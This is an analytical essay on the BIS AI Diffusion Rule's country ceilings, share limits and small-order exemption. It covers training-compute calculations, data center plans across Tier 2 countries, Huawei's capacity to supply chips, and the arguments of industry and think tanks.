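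The obvious size to test is 10^26 operations, the threshold at which BIS began to control model weights. BIS chose that threshold because government experts agreed that models trained with this much computation would make dangerous activities significantly easier. According to CSIS, the threshold is ten times the computation used to train GPT-4 and other leading models of 2023 and early 2024.

50,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.98 × 10^19 operations per second

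10^26 ÷ (1.98 × 10^19) ≈ 5.06 million seconds ≈ 58 days

So a single buyer with a country's whole allowance would have had enough computing power to train a model at the threshold in about two months. At 30% utilization it would have taken 78 days, and at 50%, 47 days. The same calculation gives these results for other limits in the rule:

| H100s | Where the number appears | Days to perform 10^26 operations | Operations in one year |
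|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | Small-order exemption | 1,720 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 16,000 | Tier 1 buyer's certificate | 183 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 40,000 | First NVEU limit | 73 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| 50,000 | Country ceiling | 58 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | Doubled country ceiling | 29 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 320,000 | Last NVEU limit | 9 | 4.0 × 10^27 |

Whether the ceiling was too high for its purpose depends on what "the frontier" means. CSIS took the rule to define it as 10^26 operations, and by that definition the ceiling alone did not stop buyers from reaching it. But elsewhere in the preamble, BIS described the frontier as "constantly advancing" and made up of the largest and most advanced models at any given time. A country with enough chips to train a 10^26-operation model in two months would still have been behind if leading developers had moved on to much larger models.

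The calculation also assumes that one company bought all 50,000 chips and used them for a single model. BIS allowed one company to buy a country's whole allowance, but this would have been unlikely in a country with several large buyers. According to Patel and colleagues, even a company with enough chips could train controlled models only in Tier 1, and staying under a country's ceiling did not exempt it from the authorizations that such training required.

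CSIS described the ceiling as roughly double what OpenAI used for GPT-4, which reportedly trained on about 25,000 of Nvidia's previous-generation A100 chips. That comparison is based on the number of chips, but an A100 has a TPP of only about 5,000, so the ceiling was more than six times the GPT-4 cluster's computing power.

The small-order exemption fits BIS's description much better. BIS said it covered quantities "well below" what the most advanced models required, and 1,700 H100s would have needed almost five years to perform 10^26 operations. A buyer who used the full exemption every January and trained one model continuously on all the chips could have reached the threshold around mid-2027. By then, a competitor with newer chips and better algorithms would have made the model obsolete.

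Two of these results may show where BIS got its numbers. Training on 1,700 H100s for a year takes about 2 × 10^25 operations. BIS used the same figure in its controls on weights, as an amount of extra training that a developer could always give a published model without needing a license for the result. 16,000 H100s would take almost exactly half a year to reach 10^26. BIS may have worked backwards from training runs of a certain length, which would explain why it settled on 1,700. But both matches depend on assuming 40% utilization, and BIS mentioned neither.

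### BIS's forecast and the clusters companies built

BIS's implied forecast was accurate at first. The NVEU limit for late 2025 was 100,000 H100s, which implies a leading cluster of that size in late 2024. The largest American cluster at the time was Colossus, which Elon Musk's xAI had built in Memphis. A news article reported that Colossus had come online with 100,000 H100s and that Musk planned to double it. CSIS linked to that article but wrote that 100,000 H100s would be three times the capacity of Colossus.

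In July 2025, Musk wrote on X that Colossus had 230,000 chips, including 30,000 of the newer GB200s. That is about 276,000 H100-equivalents when converted by TPP. BIS's schedule implies 220,000 for that quarter and 270,000 for the next, so xAI was about three months ahead of the forecast.

The forecast for 2026 looks far too low. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues were tracking more than ten American campuses of about one gigawatt each that would start up over the next two years. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, one gigawatt could power about 700,000 H100s, more than twice the 320,000 that BIS's schedule implies. Musk's post also announced a second xAI site, whose first batch would be 550,000 GB200s and GB300s, or at least 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

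A campus may hold more than one cluster, and companies do not always finish what they announce. But if even one of these sites filled up with chips during 2026, an NVEU limited to 320,000 H100s in 2027 would have been more than a year behind. BIS could have raised the limit in its annual review, but otherwise the schedule would have become stricter than the 12-month principle it was based on.

The country ceiling did not rise on a schedule, as the NVEU limit did. At 50,000 H100s, it was higher than the first NVEU limit of 40,000, so in the first quarter of 2025 an ordinary buyer could in theory have received more chips than a fully vetted company. This would hardly have mattered, because exporters did not have to comply until May, by which time the NVEU limit had risen to 60,000. By 2027, one NVEU could have received more than six times the country ceiling.

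The ceiling can also be dated from BIS's schedule of NVEU limits, which was meant to keep NVEUs one year behind the leading clusters. The ceiling of 50,000 falls between the limits for the first and second quarters of 2025, so it corresponds to a leading cluster from about spring 2024. At the end of 2027, a buyer with the entire 50,000 would have been about three and a half years behind.

*Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes a planned European network of 19 public computing centers, called "AI Factories", for researchers, startups and small companies, each with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents. Two of the largest would have filled a Tier 2 country's ceiling, although companies trying to build the world's most advanced model would not have been their main users.

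### A fixed ceiling and faster chips

A ceiling fixed in TPP allows fewer chips as each chip gets faster. Using Nvidia's published speeds for dense calculations, the two fixed limits come to:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the country ceiling | Chips in one year of small orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,825 | 49,900 | 1,700 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 | 747 |
| GPU in a GB200 system | 40,000 | 19,750 | 672 |
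| GPU in a GB300 system | 60,000 | 13,200 | 448 |

CSIS made the same conversion and extended it to 2027. It calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to 21,987 B200s or 13,192 GB300s. To project to 2027, it used Epoch AI's estimate that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, and arrived at about 6,373 of the chips it expected that year. The small-order exemption fell to about 217 of those chips. CSIS cautioned that Nvidia's future chips could improve faster or slower than that estimate.

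The decline could well have been faster. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years among chips released from the mid-2000s through 2025. At that rate, the number of top chips within the ceiling would fall by more than three-quarters in three years, compared with about two-thirds at the rate CSIS used.

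But CSIS's heading for this calculation, "the shrinking reality", is somewhat misleading. The total TPP stays at 790 million, whether it comes from 50,000 older chips or 13,200 newer ones. The cost is also similar. CSIS put the price of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, and Patel and colleagues estimated that a cluster of 20,000 GB200s or 13,000 GB300s, enough to use up a country's ceiling, would cost around $1 billion. Having fewer chips can even be an advantage, since by Nvidia's power ratings 13,200 GB300 GPUs need about half as much electricity as 50,000 H100s.

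The ceiling did lose some real value with newer chips, because BIS counts only a chip's highest TPP at any bit length. The GB300's figure of 60,000 comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers, which developers use mainly for running models. On 16-bit numbers, which they have traditionally used for training, its TPP would be 40,000. A country that filled its ceiling with GB300s would have had about a third less 16-bit computing power than one that filled it with H100s. Training a model with 10^26 operations in 16-bit would have taken 88 days on the GB300s, compared with 58 on the H100s.

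Another problem is that TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 years, less than half as fast as 16-bit arithmetic speed. Total bandwidth under a fixed TPP ceiling therefore falls with each new generation of chips. By Nvidia's specifications, 13,200 GB300 GPUs have about 37% less bandwidth than 50,000 H100s. This would have hurt companies that run chatbots for many users, because producing text often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed.

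These losses are small compared with the growth in leading developers' computing power. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. If that continued, the computing power needed for a leading model at the start of 2025 would have been 0.8% to 1.6% of that needed at the end of 2027. Doubling a country's ceiling in return for security assurances would have offset about half a year of this growth.

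Better algorithms had the opposite effect. If they halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as Egan estimated, then 50,000 H100s at the end of 2027 could do what would have taken more than a million at the start of 2025. The ceiling therefore became looser over time as a way of keeping a particular dangerous ability out of reach, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, even though it became stricter as a way of keeping other countries behind the United States.

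BIS designed several of its other limits to adjust over time. The NVEU limits rose on a schedule, the share limits grew with each company's fleet, and the threshold for controlling model weights would rise once developers published the weights of more powerful models. Only the country ceiling and the small-order exemption were fixed amounts. BIS did not explain the difference, but it said it wanted the ceiling to encourage companies to apply for pre-approval, and a ceiling that fell further behind each year would have strengthened that incentive.

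### The unexplained percentages

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated the 50%, 25% and 7% limits in the rule's preamble without giving a reason. Other official documents add only the rule's general aim. Its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), repeats the percentages and cites national security adviser Jake Sullivan, who said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries.

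Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, defended the policy at a symposium in April 2025. According to The National (2025), he argued that the United States and its allies should be careful where they send computing power because it is fundamental to AI and they have an extraordinary advantage in it. That is a reason to have limits, but not a reason to choose 7% over 5% or 10%.

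BIS may have chosen the first two percentages by rounding the existing distribution of AI data center capacity and making the results minimums. The best clue is that, in the SemiAnalysis data that CSIS used, the United States had over 50% of the world's capacity and Tier 1 had more than 75%, close to the minimum shares that BIS set for cloud firms. Choosing them this way would fit the purpose the Carnegie Endowment described, which was to keep most of the world's computing power, and the most critical data centers, in the United States and its closest partners.

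It would also have made the limits easy for most large companies to accept. Patel and colleagues estimated that for the next few years all the major American cloud companies would have well over half of their computing power in the United States and safely more than 75% in Tier 1, so the 50% and 25% limits would have had no immediate effect on them. However, there is no direct evidence that BIS used these data. The match is also only approximate, because the figures cover the whole industry's data center capacity, while BIS's limits applied to each company's chips.

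The 7% limit is harder to explain. Together with the 25% limit, it meant that a company had to use at least four Tier 2 countries to fill its allowance, so BIS may have wanted to avoid too much dependence on any one government. But an 8% limit would also have required at least four.

Another possibility is that BIS wanted to prevent a company from building a leading cluster in a single Tier 2 country. Its NVEU schedule makes it possible to test this. For early 2025, the schedule implies a leading cluster of 120,000 H100s:

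120,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.7 million H100-equivalents

Only a company with at least that many chips worldwide could have built such a cluster in one Tier 2 country. For 2026, when the implied cluster was 320,000 H100s, the threshold would have been about 4.6 million. The White House expected 7% to amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips", so officials apparently knew the largest companies could exceed 120,000 in one country. If BIS wanted to keep leading clusters out of Tier 2, the 7% limit was too high to stop the companies most able to build them.

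Of the three percentages, 7% was also the one large companies were most likely to reach. Patel and colleagues found that Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia would bring it right up to the 7% limit, and that Oracle was far over the limits. They called the rule "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, meaning it served those companies' interests. The 7% limit is weak evidence for this. It would have hurt Oracle more than Microsoft, but Microsoft would probably have left itself more room in Malaysia if it had chosen the number.

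The basis for 7% remains unknown. BIS published no calculation, so a company or government that wanted a different percentage could not have shown that BIS had miscalculated.

### One ceiling for every country

BIS justified what it called "uniform default country allocations" by saying they would limit diversion and encourage companies to qualify for pre-approval. These are reasons to have a ceiling, but they don't require it to be the same in every country.

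A better argument for giving every country the same ceiling is that an AI model takes as many chips to train in Iceland as in India, and anyone who steals or misuses it can do the same harm. If BIS wanted to stop clusters from growing beyond a certain size without its security conditions, that size did not depend on the country's population.

Ceilings based on population would have been very high for large countries or very low for small ones. About 150 countries were in Tier 2, according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, so their ceilings together came to about 7.5 million H100s. If BIS had divided that total among the roughly 5 billion people in those countries, India's ceiling would have been about 2 million H100s, more than six times the largest cluster implied by BIS's schedule, and Iceland's would have been about 600. BIS could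 have lowered India's ceiling by reducing the total, but then many small countries would have been allowed fewer chips than a single buyer could get under the small-order exemption.

The argument from training is weaker for other uses of chips. Hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses need computing power roughly in proportion to the number of people they serve. A uniform ceiling would have left Iceland with far more than it could use while Indian companies competed for what was left under India's. BIS could reply that American cloud companies could build in India outside the ceiling and that Indian companies could apply to become NVEUs. The strength of that reply depends on how quickly BIS would have approved the companies, and on whether India's government was willing to make an agreement with the United States.

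Equal ceilings also allowed more chips in regions divided into more countries. The European Union's 17 Tier 2 members, with about 130 million people, would have had a combined ceiling of 850,000 H100s, while India, with more than ten times as many people, would have had 50,000. The 17 could not have pooled their allowances for one large cluster, but a European company could have spread its ordinary licenses over several neighboring countries, which an Indian company building only at home could not have done.

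Critics objected most to treating very different governments alike. CSIS pointed out that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in the same group as Yemen. Patel and colleagues noted that the United States sells F-35 fighter jets to Singapore, while forces in Yemen attack American tankers. They took Singapore's placement as a sign of how much smuggling US officials believed was going through it. BIS could refuse any application that looked suspicious, so Yemen would not necessarily have received 50,000 H100s. But officially, Yemen and Singapore had the same presumption of approval, up to the same number of chips.

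The ceiling was a weak defense against smuggling in countries with little legitimate demand. If a country's legitimate buyers wanted only 2,000 chips, smugglers could have set up companies there to apply for the remaining 48,000. In a country with large legitimate demand, honest buyers would have used up the allowance. An order for 20,000 chips would have stood out in a small country, though, and BIS's reviewers would have had good reason to question it.

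BIS set a uniform ceiling rather than lower ones for countries with weak export controls or little demand and higher ones for close partners. To vary the ceilings, it would have had to rank about 150 governments in public and defend each ranking, after already offending several allies by leaving them out of Tier 1. Every government would also have had a reason to lobby for a higher ceiling. With a uniform ceiling, BIS could negotiate only with the governments that wanted more, and offer them up to twice as much in exchange for assurances.

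That approach still gave governments a reason for resentment. CSIS argued that telling a country it is unlikely to lead in AI is very different from telling it that it may not try. Most Tier 2 countries had no realistic plans to build a leading cluster, so the ceiling would have had little practical effect on them. But BIS had published a number that applied to all of them and said it was meant to keep them short of the frontier.

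## Who would have been constrained, and at what cost

Developers usually announce a data center's size in megawatts (MW) of electricity, while BIS set its limits in computing power. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a country's ceiling of 50,000 H100s corresponds to about 70 MW. Nvidia's newer GB300 chips would need about half that for the same computing power.

### Planned data centers and the country ceilings

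In January 2025, Patel and colleagues were tracking about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction in Malaysia, as much as Meta had used a year earlier to serve all its traffic worldwide. The May 2025 agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates includes a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Egan. That month, HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned AI company, announced plans for up to 0.5 gigawatts of data centers with Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries was planning a 3-gigawatt site. Poland has joined the Baltic states in a bid for one of the European Union's planned AI "gigafactories", each of which is supposed to hold about 100,000 advanced chips.

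| Country | Plan | Power | H100s it could run | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | All data centers under construction | 3,000 MW | 2.1 million | 43 |
| United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi campus | 5,000 MW | 3.6 million | 71 |
| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN's data centers | 500 MW | 357,000 | 7 |
| India | Reliance's site | 3,000 MW | 2.1 million | 43 |
| Poland | One gigafactory | 140 MW | 100,000 | 2 |

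These multiples are for full sites, and few would have been full by the end of 2027. Announcements are also a poor guide to demand. A Brazilian developer, Scala Data Centers, has proposed a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" next to a large electrical substation, but Patel and colleagues point out that it still needs a customer that wants it and can afford it.

Even so, Malaysia would almost certainly have reached its ceiling. To reach it, chips bought under ordinary licenses had to fill only 2.3% of the 3 gigawatts, and Patel and colleagues thought only AI could explain so much capacity in one place. The ceiling would have hurt local operators most, along with the companies that build data centers and rent them to cloud firms. American cloud companies could have used some of the space under the share limits.

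In the Emirates, the outcome would have depended more on pre-approval. If G42 had become an NVEU, its final allowance of 320,000 H100s would have used about 450 MW, or 9% of the planned campus's power. American UVEUs could have filled some of the rest. To fill the whole campus with H100s and stay within the 7% country limit, they would have needed a combined total of about 51 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what all customers worldwide bought from 2022 through 2025.

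Saudi Arabia could have exceeded its ceiling with one purchase. The first phase of HUMAIN's plan was 18,000 GB300 chips, which total about 1.08 billion TPP, over a third more than the ceiling.

It is less certain that the cap would have constrained India. Patel and colleagues found that large American cloud companies were driving much of the growth there, and a UVEU's chips would not have counted against the cap. But if Reliance had used ordinary licenses, filling about a fortieth of its site would have used up India's entire cap.

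Poland could probably have stayed under its ceiling through 2027, because a gigafactory takes years to build, but the ceiling would have caused trouble at the planning stage. A company bidding to build a gigafactory in Poland would have had to explain where it would get twice the country's allowance of chips, while a German or French company bidding to build one at home would not.

How much each country would have lost also depends on the rules it had before. The Gulf states already needed a license for every order, so Patel and colleagues described the AI Diffusion Rule as more permissive for them. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand would have gone from unrestricted imports to a fixed limit. CSIS noted that Malaysia had been on track to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026.

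Most Tier 2 countries would never have come near the ceiling. Patel and colleagues estimated that AI chips would account for just over 5 gigawatts of data center capacity across Tier 2 by 2027. That is about 3.6 million H100s, less than half of the 7.5 million allowed in total under about 150 country ceilings. If Malaysia accounted for 3 of the 5 gigawatts, the other countries would have averaged about 13 MW each, or fewer than 10,000 H100s. In Malawi or Fiji, the roughly 70 MW needed to run a full allocation would be a substantial share of the national electricity supply.

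It is harder to say which countries would have come close to the ceiling. CSIS named Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Emirates as the economies with the most to lose. Egypt was not among them, but in September 2026 it announced its first large AI data center, a 200 MW site worth $1 billion (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). That much power could run about 143,000 H100s, nearly three times the ceiling, but at the price CSIS used, $1 billion would buy only about 40,000, which is below the ceiling.

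An article in The Diplomat argued that the 50,000-chip cap would have done little to hold back even a country that reached it, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model on just over 2,000 chips. That is a fair point about training a model that follows close behind the leaders, but companies also need chips to serve their users. Rhodium Group observed that DeepSeek's app lost momentum in early 2025 because the company didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. DeepSeek now plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a single data center.

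### The largest cloud companies

Among the large American cloud companies, the share limits would mainly have affected Oracle and, in Malaysia, Microsoft, according to Patel and colleagues.

The companies' announcements for Malaysia in 2024 provide a rough check on the 7% limit. Suppose that each company spent half of the announced sum on H100s at $25,000 each:

| Company | Announced investment in Malaysia | H100s that half would buy | Worldwide total needed to stay within 7% |
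|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $6.5 billion | 130,000 | 1.9 million |
| Amazon | $6.2 billion | 124,000 | 1.8 million |
| Microsoft | $2.2 billion | 44,000 | 630,000 |
| Google | $2 billion | 40,000 | 570,000 |

The half share for chips is a guess, since the companies would also have to pay for land, buildings and ordinary servers. But the results fit what Patel and colleagues found. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips of the H100's generation in 2024 alone, so a required total of 630,000 would put Microsoft near its limit. Oracle would have needed three times as many chips as Microsoft, and it owned far fewer.

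Amazon's figure looks worse than it is, because its plan for Malaysia runs until 2038 and most of the spending would come after 2027. Amazon and Google could also have raised their totals by counting many of the AI chips they design themselves.

Oracle could have solved its problem in Malaysia by expanding elsewhere, because each gigawatt of H100s it added in the United States (about 714,000 chips) would have raised its Malaysian limit by 50,000 chips. But that expansion would have taken years and cost tens of billions of dollars, while Oracle's competitors could have started building in Malaysia at once.

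### Where buyers could have gone instead

The main argument against the limits is that countries stopped from buying American chips would have turned to Chinese suppliers, and the United States would have lost more than it gained. Egan quotes Oracle's suggestion to rename the rule the "Export Control Framework for the Advancement of Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, and SMIC". SMIC, a Chinese company, manufactures Huawei's chips.

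The ceilings would have stopped some purchases in Malaysia and the Gulf. But a buyer that couldn't get a license could still have rented American chips from a UVEU in its own country or from a data center in Tier 1, or applied to become an NVEU. Many buyers would probably have taken one of these options, especially if they wanted computing power and didn't care who owned the chips.

Governments that wanted independence would have been less satisfied. Brookings expected Brazil, India, Israel and the Emirates to invest in supply chains outside US jurisdiction. CSIS thought a group of Tier 2 countries might take a "Third Way" and build mid-range AI technologies that gave them enough autonomy without matching the United States. It also expected them to rely more on open-source models, since BIS did not control published weights. Such models are easy to use, but building an independent chip supply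 would take much longer. Egan found that no alternative supply chain existed for the most advanced AI, although several US allies control essential parts of the current one.

That leaves Chinese chips. Huawei's attempts to sell its Ascend AI chips abroad show how buyers have responded so far:

- In May 2025, a Malaysian minister announced that the country would be the first outside China to deploy Ascend chips. Within days the government was playing down its involvement, Fortune (2025) reported.
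- By July 2025, Huawei had offered a few thousand older Ascend 910B chips to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It had no finalized deals, and there was little interest in the Emirates, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*.
- In June 2026, the head of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America said the company was considering deploying Ascend chips there, as reported by Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.
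- In August 2026, Huawei bid to build AI data centers for Egypt's government with 2,008 Ascend chips. It had spent more than a year trying to sell such chips abroad without completing a deal, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. The State Department tried to organize a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, and Egypt soon announced its 200 MW data center with Nvidia technology.
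- In September 2026, Malaysia was considering Huawei chips for a $494 million government AI project despite a US warning, as Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, reported.

Buyers seem to have preferred Nvidia when they could get it. But these cases are a weak test of the argument, because no country had a ceiling at the time. A Malaysian operator that had just lost its chance to buy Nvidia chips might have been much more interested in Huawei's offer. The 2026 project also shows that a government may consider Chinese chips even without a quota, perhaps to avoid depending on one country.

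The United States had other ways to discourage these purchases. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate US export controls, and Rhodium Group thought Washington might go further and bar companies that dealt with Huawei from the American financial system. The Diplomat pointed out that working closely with China could also hurt a country's chances of getting more American chips.

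A Huawei offer could affect American policy even if it was unsuccessful. In July 2025 the Commerce Department had not yet approved chip shipments for the Gulf deals announced in May. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that Trump administration officials who favored the deals saw Huawei's export attempts as another reason to move ahead with them.

### How much Huawei could supply

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The 910C performs about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 12,480, or 79% of an H100's:

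600,000 × 12,480 ≈ 7.5 billion TPP ≈ 473,000 H100-equivalents

If Huawei had exported all of these chips, they would have equaled about nine and a half country ceilings. If the ceilings had blocked a tenth of the 5 gigawatts of AI capacity expected in Tier 2, Huawei would have had to export about 450,000 910Cs to replace the lost capacity, which is three-quarters of a year's planned production.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared Huawei with Nvidia using assumptions deliberately generous to Huawei. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, it would produce only about 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's total computing power in those years. The percentage would fall because Nvidia was growing faster. These figures don't by themselves rule out exports by Huawei, since 4% of Nvidia's output could still supply several medium-sized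 countries.

The bigger obstacle is demand inside China. In September 2026, Huawei could not make enough chips for its Chinese customers and had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek's planned data center alone would need about 80 times as many chips as Huawei offered Egypt. Stan estimated that the Egyptian offer was equivalent to a few hundred top Nvidia chips, roughly what one buyer could have received in a year under the small-order exemption.

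Estimates of Huawei's chip defect rates differ. In its 2025 submission to BIS, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the American AI developer Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20% of Huawei's 910B chips were free of defects, with no improvement since 2020. Rhodium Group pointed to a Financial Times report that SMIC had raised the defect-free share of Ascend chips from 20% to 40% in a year. If the second account is right, a factory could have doubled its output of working chips without any new equipment.

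Anthropic also calculated that Huawei's 910C does half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's GB200. This would matter less in the Gulf, where electricity is cheap, than in a country with a weak grid. Huawei's chips are also harder to adopt because most AI software is built for Nvidia's. The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese companies still train their models mainly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips to run them. A foreign buyer that only wanted to run existing models could therefore have accepted Huawei's chips more easily than one that wanted to train its own.

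Huawei can now serve foreign customers without selling them chips. On 30 November 2026, it began renting clusters of its Ascend 950 chips to customers overseas, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). It is unclear how much capacity Huawei has set aside for them, and every chip it uses for them is one fewer for Chinese customers. Huawei plans new generations of Ascend chips for 2027 and 2028, each with twice the computing power of the last.

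Patel and colleagues called the argument about Huawei incorrect in January 2025, and CSIS said that Chinese companies couldn't replace Nvidia in the short term. On the evidence through 2026, both were right about the period the ceilings covered. Huawei could have supplied a few small government projects, but not Malaysia or the Gulf. The argument is stronger for the years after 2027, when Huawei may have chips to spare and some countries may still resent the ceilings. The Diplomat made this longer-term argument, but conceded that Chinese chips were still too weak and scarce in 2025.

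### What the United States stood to lose and gain

On the day the White House announced the rule, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called it "misguided" and wrote that it would weaken America's competitiveness without making the country more secure. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, told BIS that the rule would make the United States look like an unreliable supplier and lead customers to design American technology out of their products.

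According to Brookings, lost sales might matter for security as well as profits. American chip companies spend much of their foreign revenue on designing the next generation of chips, so if the rule shrank their market, it could eventually reduce the technological lead it was supposed to protect.

Anthropic replied, in effect, that the limits would lead to few lost sales, because chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build enough data centers both in the United States and abroad. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a cap on Malaysia changes who gets the chips but not how many Nvidia sells. Anthropic saw the shortage as a reason for the limits, and warned that without them the United States could come to rely on foreign data centers within three to five years.

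Supply may not have been that tight. Patel and colleagues noted in January 2025 that H100 prices were falling sharply, and they doubted that Western demand would make up for Nvidia's lost sales to China. But they did not expect the rule to reduce total chip shipments much, because companies would build more in Tier 1 and large American cloud firms would take over some foreign projects. If supply caught up with demand, the ceilings would start to reduce Nvidia's sales.

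Lost influence is harder to measure. Egan argued that American companies should supply other countries with computing power below the most advanced level, because countries that depend on Chinese AI would be open to pressure and censorship from Beijing. She cited Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said that exporting AI to allies also strengthens the American economy. The ceilings would have allowed some of this, since UVEUs could still have built in Tier 2. But governments that wanted local companies to own the chips would have had less reason to choose American technology.

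The value of the security gain depends heavily on how soon AI becomes dangerous or decisive. Patel and colleagues thought the rule made sense if AI would soon determine whether the United States or China led the world, but was shortsighted if AI took longer to affect the economy. Anthropic expected extremely powerful systems as soon as late 2026 or 2027, so a delay of two or three years was very valuable to it. Someone who expected the same systems in 2045 would have much more reason to worry about Huawei's output in the 2030s.

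### Europe and other partners

The European Commission said the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits because it was "an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk" (quoted in Egan). It objected to the AI Diffusion Rule partly because of the single market, in which goods move freely and a company from any member state can set up in any other. Under the rule, a Polish company in Frankfurt could not have bought chips as freely as its German competitors.

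BIS could have replied that export controls can be stronger in some EU countries than in others. The EU has a common list of controlled goods, but national authorities issue the licenses and investigate violations, so a chip may be easier to divert from one member state than from another. This is a reason to assess countries separately, though BIS never published its assessments.

Poland's deputy prime minister called the decision "incomprehensible". Israel convened an emergency panel, and India signaled it would raise objections with Washington. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS had placed more than twenty NATO allies in Tier 2 (the correct number is 19) and recommended that BIS use its existing country groups. CSIS pointed out that Poland and the Baltic states had been among the strongest supporters of American security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

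Egan thought the feeling of lost sovereignty could be as damaging as any practical effect, even in countries with no plans for large AI projects.

She also linked the rule to Europe's efforts to depend less on American cloud companies, including votes in the Dutch parliament for a national cloud. That link is weak, because the Netherlands was in Tier 1 and had no ceiling, and Europeans had other disputes with the Trump administration in 2025 over trade and security. The rule may have added to their distrust, but they would probably have pursued many of the same projects without it.

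### Competition between cloud companies

A Malaysian operator that wanted 20,000 chips would have had to compete for a share of the country's cap, while Google, as a UVEU, could have brought in the same number without doing so.

The Malaysian company could have applied to become an NVEU, but CSIS thought it would have been harder for it to qualify than for large American companies, which already had most of the required security and reporting systems. Many Tier 2 companies used Chinese networking equipment because it was cheaper, and they would have had to reduce their dependence on it before BIS approved them.

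The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that the UVEU system would create a "global oligopoly" and hurt smaller American cloud companies as well as foreign ones. Brookings called the future UVEUs a "cartel" and expected them to use their close ties with regulators to protect their position. Rhodium Group thought other governments might respond by bringing competition cases.

The association also complained that one large cloud company could fill a country's ceiling. But a company that large would have had a strong reason to become a UVEU, which would have left the ceiling to smaller buyers. A more realistic danger was that buyers would apply early and order more than they needed, partly to keep chips from their competitors. BIS's requirement for a purchase order would have limited this but not prevented it.

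Patel and colleagues expected three smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, CoreWeave, Nebius and G42, to be largely unaffected because they would keep growing in Tier 1 and get licenses for Tier 2.

Microsoft's position also complicates the claim that the rule served the largest firms. In February 2025, Smith asked the Trump administration to drop the quantity limits on Tier 2 countries but keep the security standards, warning that the limits would push those countries toward China. Microsoft stood to gain customers if the rule weakened local competitors, but it also sold AI services to governments that the rule had offended. The proposal would have suited Microsoft, since it could meet strict security standards more easily than a small company could.

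### Scarcity and double counting

Brookings described the rule as a "centrally planned global computing economy". It argued that the limits would create an artificial shortage in Tier 2, raise prices there and hurt non-AI work that uses the same chips, such as analyzing large datasets or producing graphics. It also expected each UVEU to choose the three countries with the most customers and fill its 7% allowance in each. That would use 21 of the 25 percentage points and leave little for other countries.

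This overstates the shortage, because Brookings treated the 25% limit as a cap on how much UVEUs could ship to Tier 2 customers. The limit applied to where a company located its own chips, so a bank in Peru could still have rented as many as it liked in Texas. Buyers who had to keep their data at home or needed very fast responses would have had a stronger complaint, because chips in Texas might have been no use to them.

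The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to how BIS would count unfinished chips under the AI Diffusion Rule. The day after BIS published that rule, it published another under which it presumed many advanced wafers and unpackaged chips to be powerful data center chips until someone showed otherwise. Such a chip may cross several borders before it is finished. The association argued that BIS would count the chip's computing power against a country's ceiling each time, so a country with large packaging plants could exceed its ceiling without keeping any of the chips.

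The exemption for manufacturers would have prevented much of this, because BIS counted only licensed shipments. But the association said the exemption left out repair and refurbishment, and warned that a replacement for a broken chip could count as a new one. BIS had promised in the preamble to subtract failed chips, but a data center in a country at its ceiling could not have been sure of getting a spare part in time.

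### What supporters wanted to change

Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the rule and not to delay it, since Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips ahead of the May deadline. It also proposed several changes:

- Countries with strong data center security and export controls could move to a higher tier or receive more chips.
- A country with a high risk of smuggling would need an agreement with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. It would have to align its export controls with those of the US, act against smuggling and remote access by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.
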